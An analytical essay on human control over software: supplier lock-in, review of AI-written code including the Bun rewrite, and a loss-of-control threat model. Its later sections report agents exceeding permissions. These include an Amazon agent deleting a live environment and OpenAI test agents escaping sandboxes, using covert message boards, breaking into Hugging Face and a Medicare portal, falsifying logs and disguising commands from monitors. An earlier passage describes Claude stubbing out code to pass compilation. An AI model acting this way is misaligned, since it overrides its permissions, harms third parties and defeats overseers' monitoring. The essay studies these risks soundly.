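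A fallback that nobody practises will decay, as the clerks' knowledge of the diary did. Drills also reveal gaps that are hard to see on paper. During the Amazon outage, for example, the support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked customers out because another system was returning wrong responses. Its designers had prepared for that system to return no response, but not a wrong one. AWS has since said that it is building tests of how the server-management software that collapsed recovers. Drills take time, and a badly planned one can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. The Polish study also suggests that practice alone may not be enough. Its doctors regularly worked without AI, and their detection rate was lower on those days. If the tool did cause this, a drill needs to measure how well people perform and tell them the results.

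To reduce the cost of leaving a supplier, a useful exit plan includes copies of the data in a format that other programs can read, the right to use and change the software, and staff who understand it. Buyers have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract. The Post Office had relied on Horizon for 24 years before it bought some of the rights to the software, for £10 million, in 2023.

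In the appointment-software example, suppose the hospitals spend 0.2 units a year keeping such a plan current, and this holds the cost of replacement down to 7. If they leave after ten years, they will have spent 9 units in total, including 2 on the plan. That is less than the 10 units of harm they would avoid over the next five years, so leaving is worthwhile. If they never want to leave, they have spent the 2 units on insurance. In practice, it is hard to know whether the plan would work. Since January 2025, European Union rules have required banks to have exit strategies for suppliers of their critical functions, but a bank can write a convincing strategy without ever moving a service away from its supplier.

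The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has shown that a government can leave a dominant supplier. In 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source programs, although staff complained about the changeover. An email system is easier to replace than a benefits system or a hospital's records system, because many programs already use the same email standards.

Using several suppliers can protect customers from failures as well as from lock-in, provided the suppliers fail independently. Suppose two suppliers are each down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, both are down together about 0.11 per cent of the time, or nine and a half hours a year. This is still much less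 than the downtime of a single supplier, but nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

Shared causes of failure are easy to miss. During the Amazon outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach them, although the copies fell out of sync with Virginia. But some customers of Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia whichever region they used. A company that rents servers from two cloud providers could create a shared cause of failure by installing CrowdStrike's software on both. Keeping two suppliers' systems in sync also takes more software, which can fail in the way the Enactors did. A simple backup that shares little with the main system may therefore be more useful than a second copy of it. Cash is such a backup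 for the baker, as long as his customers already have some when the cash machines stop working.

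## Control over development when machines write the software

To repair or replace a system, a society needs people who can write software, or who can direct whatever writes it. AI models now produce much of the new code at some of the largest technology companies. Some researchers fear that people will lose control over development as a result, even if the models always try to do what their users ask. Their argument has four premises:

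1. To direct the development of software, people must understand it or have a reliable way to check it.
2. AI writes a growing share of software.
3. The amount of software that people review does not grow as fast.
4. AI can check the rest, but it may overlook the same errors that it makes when writing.

If all four are true, more and more software will behave in ways that nobody chose or noticed, and people will lose control of its direction without anyone deciding to give it up.

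### Directing software without reading it

Long before AI could write software, people relied on code they had not read. Programmers write in languages such as C or Rust, and a compiler translates their code into instructions for the processor. Few programmers ever look at those instructions, and most build on libraries that strangers wrote. If a bank can control its fraud department without reading compiler output, it is not obvious why it would need to read code written by a model.

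A programming language has fairly exact rules, so a compiler's output is either right or wrong, but a request in English leaves much more open. If a bank asks a model for a program that refuses suspicious payments, the model has to decide what counts as suspicious, what to do when the database is slow and whether to tell customers why a payment was refused. Someone who reads the code can find these decisions, but if nobody does, the bank may learn of them from complaints.

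Developers can also safely use libraries they haven't read only because someone can inspect the code when something seems odd. In 2024, a contributor hid a back door in xz, a widely used compression library, after spending about two years winning its maintainer's trust. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it when he investigated why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should.

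Tests are another alternative to reading the code. A test runs the software on a chosen input and checks the result, so it covers only cases that somebody thought of. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input. Proofs used to be extremely laborious. Building seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took about 20 person-years. AI may greatly reduce this work, and people would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs, since a small, well-understood program can check each step.

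This is a good objection to the first premise, but somebody still has to understand the specification. A proof that a program applies a fraud rule correctly does not show that the rule is fair. People can therefore direct software without reading its code if they understand what they asked for and can reliably check that they got it, but most software has no specification complete enough for that check.

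### How much of the code AI writes

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each say AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. All three sell AI that writes code, so they have a reason to prefer high numbers, and the numbers depend heavily on what each company counts.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 the company could attribute more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into its production code to its model Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experiments. When the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said earlier that AI wrote 90 per cent of the code on many of its teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the average for the whole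 company was closer to 50 per cent.

AI's share of code has been lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30 per cent in April 2025. It also reports that a study in *Science* attributed to AI about 29 per cent of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub.

AI can write a larger share of the code without making programmers proportionately more productive. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll, its research staff estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic suspects is also too high.

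Outside the AI companies, the evidence on whether AI speeds up programming is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, and a trial in which experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools from early 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on AI research, where the software under development is the next AI model. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work on a scale designed by the research organisation Epoch AI. On this scale, an AI system "leads" if it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and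 colleagues point out that the person who approves the result need not understand it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set and defined this target and measured its own success. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because whatever AI does worst becomes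 the bottleneck.

These figures support the second premise, at least inside the AI companies. But they measure how much of the code machines write, not how many of the decisions they make. Compilers have produced nearly all of the world's machine instructions for decades without directing software development. The share of code written by machines matters if people stop knowing what the code contains.

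### Who reads the code

He and colleagues studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which other developers normally review before it is merged into the shared version. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

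| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company had doubled its output, although AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use had raised output by about 46%. The gain did not come simply from splitting work into smaller pieces, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of it.

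Review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. Based on the percentages in the table, of every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, 39 received a written human comment and 61 did not. In place of those 100, it now handled about 310, of which about 65 received a comment and about 245 did not. On average, each reviewer commented on slightly more pull requests than before, but the number without a written human comment quadrupled.

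The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, but quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These measures are weak evidence of how good the reviews were. A reviewer who approves everything will have a high merge rate. Reversals count only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they miss a security hole that nobody has found or a design that will be hard to change in three years. He and colleagues conclude only that the company did not suffer a sudden drop in quality. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

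Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organisations and found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so the fall is roughly what would happen if people wrote about as many comments as before on more code. Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to adopt a new kind of audit, and this finding supports their case, but they also report evidence that weakens it. Human reviewers still looked at about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but the difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

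Other studies differ on how closely people review code written with or by AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than those from people.

Programmers learn what their colleagues are building by reviewing their code. Engineers at Microsoft argued in 2015 that code reviews seldom find bugs serious enough to block a change, which might explain why the company that He and colleagues studied could cut back on reviews without obvious harm. But if programmers stop reading one another's work, fewer of them may know the system even if the number of bugs stays the same, and counting merges and reversals would not detect that loss.

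Companies could also keep up by limiting how much code they accept. If they can properly read only 100 changes, they do not have to merge 310. The third premise is true mainly because companies are rewarded immediately for output but not for understanding, and a company that slowed down to read would have to compete with others that did not.

### When AI checks AI

The obvious response is to have AI do the reading. Bodkin et al. quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he and his colleagues had no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's model to read what the first had produced.

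AI reviewers do catch errors that human engineers miss. Anthropic estimated that having Claude automatically review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website. But Anthropic describes the test as Claude catching mistakes made by the company's engineers, so it is weak evidence about how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

The difference matters because two checks, like two cloud suppliers, protect much less when their failures have a shared cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reviewer misses 20 per cent of bugs. If a second reviewer misses 20 per cent independently, both miss 20% × 20% = 4 per cent. Now suppose that both are copies of one model, and that 10 per cent of bugs are of a kind the model never recognises. To miss 20 per cent overall, each copy must miss about 11 per cent of the remaining bugs. The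 share that both miss is then

**10% + 90% × 11% × 11% ≈ 11%**

which is nearly three times as many. A hundred more copies could not bring it below 10 per cent.

Human programmers share blind spots too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. So the fourth premise shows that several copies of one model provide less protection than the same number of independent reviewers would, but not that AI reviewers are worse than human ones. Nobody knows how large the overlap in errors is for current models, and it probably differs between kinds of bug.

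Not every automatic check is an AI model. Compilers, tests and proof checkers aren't trained on the same data as the model that wrote the code, so there is no particular reason to expect them to share its mistakes. A 2026 project relied on them on a very large scale.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. Jarred Sumner created it, and Anthropic, whose coding tool Claude Code depends on it, bought it in December 2025. Bun was written in 535,496 lines of a language called Zig, not counting comments, and it had crashes and memory leaks. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days in May 2026 as the only engineer, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.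 He thinks the work would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. Sumner works for Anthropic and used a model the company had not yet released, so his account also advertises a product.

Sumner could not have read all of it in that time. At an assumed careful rate of 400 lines an hour, he would have needed about 1,339 hours, or 167 eight-hour days, to read 535,496 lines. In 11 such days he could have read 35,200 of them, or 6.6 per cent. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would have taken him more than three hours to read. The merged change in fact added just over a million lines, which would take about 315 eight-hour days to read.

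Sixteen engineers could still have carefully read the 535,496 lines in the same 11 days. The reading would have taken 167 days of work and, at an assumed 1,000 dollars a day, cost about as much as the AI, which Sumner prices at around 165,000 dollars. The Bun project skipped a full reading because other checks were cheaper and faster.

The most important check was Bun's existing test suite, which worked on both the old and new versions because it was written in a third language, TypeScript. On one Linux system, it ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after it had passed the suite on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. The Rust compiler provided another check by reporting about 16,000 errors, which Claude then fixed.

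One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasons for it, and were told to assume it was wrong. After the merge, the team added fuzzing, which feeds software many unusual inputs to make it fail. By July, the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

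Sumner spent much of his time supervising the process. He talked to Claude for about three hours about how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, read the resulting rules and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. When he later asked for the code to compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty stubs, so he changed the instructions to make reviewers reject such workarounds. He also read much of the code alongside the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

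The new version fixed 128 bugs in the old one but had 19 known regressions, meaning things that no longer worked. The team has fixed all 19. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer outside the company, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic had shipped it.

Two of the regressions show what the checks missed. One line of the old code added a file to a list and confirmed the result. An almost identical line in Rust is left out of the finished product, so the file never reached the list. The line looked right, compiled, and worked in the version that developers use for testing. A tired human reader might easily have missed the error too.

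In the other case, Claude left a placeholder value of 64 where a much larger number belonged. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. A comment beside the value marked it as a placeholder. Anyone reading that file carefully would probably have asked about it, but the tests and the AI reviewers did not flag it.

The port is good evidence that people can direct a very large change without reading most of it. But Sumner already had the old program, which fully described what the new one should do, and tests that had accumulated over years. His team could also understand the new code because it closely resembled code they already knew. A company that asks AI for an entirely new system has none of these advantages, and if the same AI writes both the system and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

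### Do programmers still understand their code?

In randomised experiments published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how using AI affects what programmers learn. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the rest. The assistant had not made them significantly faster. Bodkin and colleagues cite the study's conclusion that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. The finding is more credible because the research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and goes against the company's commercial interest.

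The experiment measured what people learned from a short task, so it can't show whether experienced engineers lose their understanding of a system they have worked on for years. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who mostly let it write the code, so the effect depends on how people use the tool.

He and his colleagues cite a controlled experiment on a different question, in which developers who took over code that others had written with AI assistance did not find it harder to maintain. This fits with the opinion of many Anthropic employees that Claude's code is now about as good as their own. But code can be easy to understand without anyone having taken the time to understand it.

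Some people at AI companies describe having less control over their own work as models do more of it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that his colleagues were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models drive. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, and other employees may feel differently. OpenAI also reports that fewer researchers now come to the office hours that several teams set up to help with failing experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Researchers get help from agents instead, presumably faster, but the office hours also helped people learn how the company's systems worked.

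### Writing, understanding and choosing

People might stop writing software and still understand it, or stop understanding it and still choose what it is for.

| | Who writes the code | Who understands it | Who chooses its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer working by hand | She does | She does | She or her employer |
| The port of Bun | Claude | Sumner's team, partly through the old code | Sumner |
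| A baker who asks AI for an ordering system | AI | Perhaps nobody | The baker |
| AI that picks and runs its own research projects | AI | Perhaps nobody | AI, within a budget that people set |

Letting machines write the code is ordinary delegation, like an architect leaving the bricklaying to builders. Sumner had more control over Bun's future after the port, because he could finally do something about the crashes.

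At present, people also appear to choose the goals. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system, and high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what its agents produce. In one project at Anthropic, agents designed every experiment and achieved far more than two human researchers had, but people had chosen the problem and how to score the answers.

This may change. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are therefore useful for correcting a researcher's mistakes, but still worse than a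 researcher who is on the right track.

People can still choose what their software is for, and this is the best reason to reject the argument's conclusion. A health minister directs the building of a hospital without understanding concrete, so a society could direct its software without understanding code. But the minister has engineers and inspectors who understand concrete, can tell her if the plans are unsafe, and sometimes disagree with one another. If the baker asks the same AI model that wrote his ordering software whether the software treats customers fairly, he doesn't get a comparable independent check. He chose to sell bread online, but he may not have chosen to keep every customer's address forever or to offer the best delivery times to big spenders, and he can't object to rules he doesn't know about.

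Understanding is therefore the part of control most at risk, and a society needs some of it to make software serve the purposes people choose. Enough people need to know how the important parts work and be able to take over if a model fails or its supplier withdraws it, though not every programmer has to read every line.

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test for this directly. Auditors would pick a piece of work at an AI company and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain its design and results without AI help. Staff would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody fully can. If they could not explain an important part of their work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until they could.

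The audits could be few because they only have to detect a widespread problem. If a fraction *f* of the company's projects would fail, and auditors choose *n* projects at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

**1 − (1 − *f*)^*n***

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. No company has tried such audits, and staff might cram for them. An engineer could also pass by perfectly explaining a system that the people who depend on it would never have chosen.

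## Control over deployment when software acts without permission

Engineers can fully understand a system and still find that it has moved somewhere nobody authorized. For most programs, though, decisions about where they run, what they can access and when they stop are easy to enforce. A hospital's booking software runs on the hospital's servers and reads the appointments, but it doesn't read the payroll because nobody wrote code to do that. Bugs aside, it can do only what its makers and buyers decided.

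An AI agent works out its own steps, so if it has a web browser, it can try to open any page, including pages its operator never thought of. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, therefore distinguish an agent's affordances from its permissions. An affordance is something the agent's surroundings make possible, such as opening web pages, and a permission is authorisation to use it in a certain way, such as reading only public pages. The operator can enforce a permission by blocking everything else, or just write it in the agent's instructions. An agent could ignore the instructions or find a way round the block.

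Stix and colleagues advise operators to ask whether a task needs an affordance, to consider every action it would make possible, and to grant the fewest permissions the task requires. They also advise more caution where mistakes could do serious harm, as in power grids or the armed forces. The advice is sound, but considering every possible action is hard because the agent may find some that the operator didn't think of.

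### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix and colleagues propose grading events into three degrees, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both stopping the AI system from doing anything further and halting whatever it has already started.

| Degree | What happens | Approximate cost |
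|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Under 1.4 billion dollars |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but possible | From 1.4 billion dollars upwards |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | About 550 trillion dollars |

The lower threshold comes from a US government risk assessment of 2011, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least a billion dollars. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They then placed events on a scale from 0 to 100:

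**score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)**

An event that costs 10 million dollars scores 47. The threshold for bounded loss is 62, which corresponds to a cost 140 times as high.

Stix and colleagues used the same cost figure for both criteria because the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately. Cost is a convenient measure, but an unstoppable agent that did little damage would get a low score, even though it would be an obvious case of lost control.

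The scheme also rests on imagined events. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, but they could estimate the cost of only 12. Even the least costly of these would cost about 30 billion dollars, so none is a deviation. The real incidents of 2025 and 2026 described below are all deviations.

### The state of vulnerability

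*The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a society as being in a "state of vulnerability" when a single trigger could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. This requires at least one advanced AI system that already has the necessary capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions, or can acquire them by itself. The trigger could be misalignment between the system's goals and its operators', or an ordinary malfunction.

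People can create a state of vulnerability by giving capable systems wide access because it is useful. A system can also create it by extending its own access beyond what its operators intended. Society then stays safe only if no trigger occurs or safeguards stop every one that does. Nobody can prove in advance that safeguards will always work, and every new model, use or permission adds another chance of failure. Stix and colleagues therefore think society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually. They recommend delaying the state of vulnerability for as long as possible and then relying on several layers of safeguards.

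The conclusion depends on how the risk varies from one change to the next. If every change carries an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, a disaster becomes more likely than not after 69 changes. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and people learn enough to halve it each time, the total chance stays below 2 per cent however many changes they make. So the argument also needs the premise that safeguards will not improve much faster than AI systems become more capable. That premise may well be true, but it concerns engineering and politics, and the comparison with dice does not establish it.

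### An Amazon coding agent with an engineer's access

In December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to examine their cloud costs stopped working for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The failure was unrelated to the much larger AWS outage that October. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

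Amazon disagreed and blamed user error, because the engineer involved had broader access than intended. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

The two accounts are compatible. Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the disruption. But it matters that an agent made the choice, because a human engineer with the same access might have hesitated before deleting a live system. Kiro apparently had the technical rights it needed, so no block failed. The agent used broader access than people had meant to grant.

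### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during a test of how well several models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they found ways around both restrictions. OpenAI had built the main model involved for internal research and did not plan to release it.

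In late May, a team at OpenAI had already observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without authorisation. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the service that hosted the board. The managers who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a new board.

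Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security warnings, detected signs of an attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they had entered its production systems, according to the forensic timeline summarised by Dubach. It then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent system had carried out the attack and that the company could not identify the model behind it.

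Hugging Face's staff also had fewer ways to respond than they had expected. They tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters, which were meant to prevent misuse, blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. The staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers instead.

OpenAI learned what its agents were doing from an alert on 19 July, eight days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day, linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and made its role public on 21 July.

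OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

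Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the tests included some security flaws that nobody could exploit as required. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. They then concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

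Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and in the logs, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and then joined it. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because the target was a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. Other agents declined to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

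The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check OpenAI's own report. Their figures for the number of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but their account of why agents acted is less reliable.

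This was a deviation by Stix and colleagues' measure. The agents obtained a limited set of internal data and some credentials, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI has since been spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing past agent activity, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, spending $1.4 billion would take more than seven years. OpenAI also mentions significant costs from delayed research but gives no figure.

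The cost was low partly because of people's safeguards and partly because the agents were mostly looking for information about a test. They had administrator-level access to several clusters at a company whose files many other organisations use. They had extended that access themselves, which is the second route into a state of vulnerability. Whether they could have done more than a billion dollars' worth of damage is unknown.

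### The Medicare portal

The intrusion into Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its records for similar cases. One had happened three weeks earlier in Australia. An agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and copied public and non-public files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the data were aggregated and that the government believes the agent did not reach personal information.

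Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

| Date in Canberra, 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
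| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials learn of it | 92 |

Reports often date the intrusion to 18 June, which is correct in universal time and puts it 84 days before OpenAI's email. For nearly the first two months, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion either. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company then waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that waiting was a mistake. He also agreed that the intrusion might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

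This too was a deviation, and it did little damage. But nobody restored control while the agent was inside the portal, because nobody knew it was there and Australian officials had no means of detecting it. The flaw stayed open for three months to anyone else who found it. A scheme based on damage gives these facts very little weight.

OpenAI's agents entered at least five Australian government websites, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The public has learned of some cases in other ways. In September, after a news report that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, OpenAI acknowledged that they had taken over wiki sites to use as message boards. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company also accepted that it should be more open about such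 events. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly companies search their own records and whom they tell. This is one reason Australia decided in November to make reporting mandatory.

### Containment errors, or agents that permission does not bind

On one reading, people made ordinary mistakes in containing software and then corrected them. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products. When it later repeated the exercise with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, it found that they could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning but did not use it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Amazon similarly gave an engineer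 too much access and then tightened its rules.

Supporters of this reading also point out that the agents had no aims of their own against people. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, told the Science Media Centre that he would be careful about the phrase "going rogue", because it suggests the system had developed its own motive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation, reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they tried to tamper with records of their work.

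On the other reading, the incidents show that withholding permission is no longer enough to stop software from acting. Operators could once assume that a program would do only what it was instructed to do. Now they have to assume that an agent may try anything that seems to help with its task, and that only a barrier it can't get past will stop it. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

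The human errors explain how the agents got so far, but not why some agents attacked targets they had noted were out of bounds. The lack of malice is little reassurance, because an agent that breaks into a company to finish a test still gains access to the company's systems. The Medicare case was less dramatic but is better evidence for the second reading, because an agent in a hacking test has been told to attack something and may simply attack too much, whereas the Medicare agent was doing desk research. When one agency's systems kept it out, it broke into another's. Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have broken into other organisations' websites, although Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no such cases on Australian government sites.

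But people regained control in all of these cases, and the agents in the two intrusions lacked the usual safeguards. The second reading is therefore well supported for experimental models with weak safeguards but still unproven for the agents most people use.

Better figures on how often agents exceed their permission would help settle this. The value of a hundredfold reduction depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. Suppose agents overstep in one run out of 1,000, and full safeguards reduce this to one in 100,000. A company with ten million runs a month would still have 100 such cases a month. OpenAI's figure comes from its own test on one set of tasks, so outsiders would need to measure the rate on ordinary work at several companies.

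OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them. If so, different training might remove the tendency. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs produced such behaviour, whether a developer's remedies address the cause, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. If retrained agents also stayed within bounds on tasks unlike those in their training, that would be strong evidence that retraining can remove the tendency. If they avoided only the kinds of intrusion that OpenAI had trained them to avoid, that would suggest the tendency remained.

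How quickly operators notice also matters. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, which had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. That is far sooner than 83 days, but the agent still got in. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Hugging Face recovered records of more than 17,000 actions from about four and a half days of the July campaign, or roughly 80 every half-hour. An operator would need automatic barriers as well as people on call to stop an agent before it does harm.

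All these measurements depend on accurate records of what agents do. OpenAI's estimate that its monitors would have caught the attack is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve them. Some of the agents also worked on ways to falsify their logs, and the outside investigators found that an agent had disguised one command as another in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The fakes they found were small and easy to spot. If later agents produce convincing ones, a low count of incidents could mean either that agents are keeping to their permissions or that operators can no longer detect when they don't.

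## Whether societies stay answerable to people they no longer need

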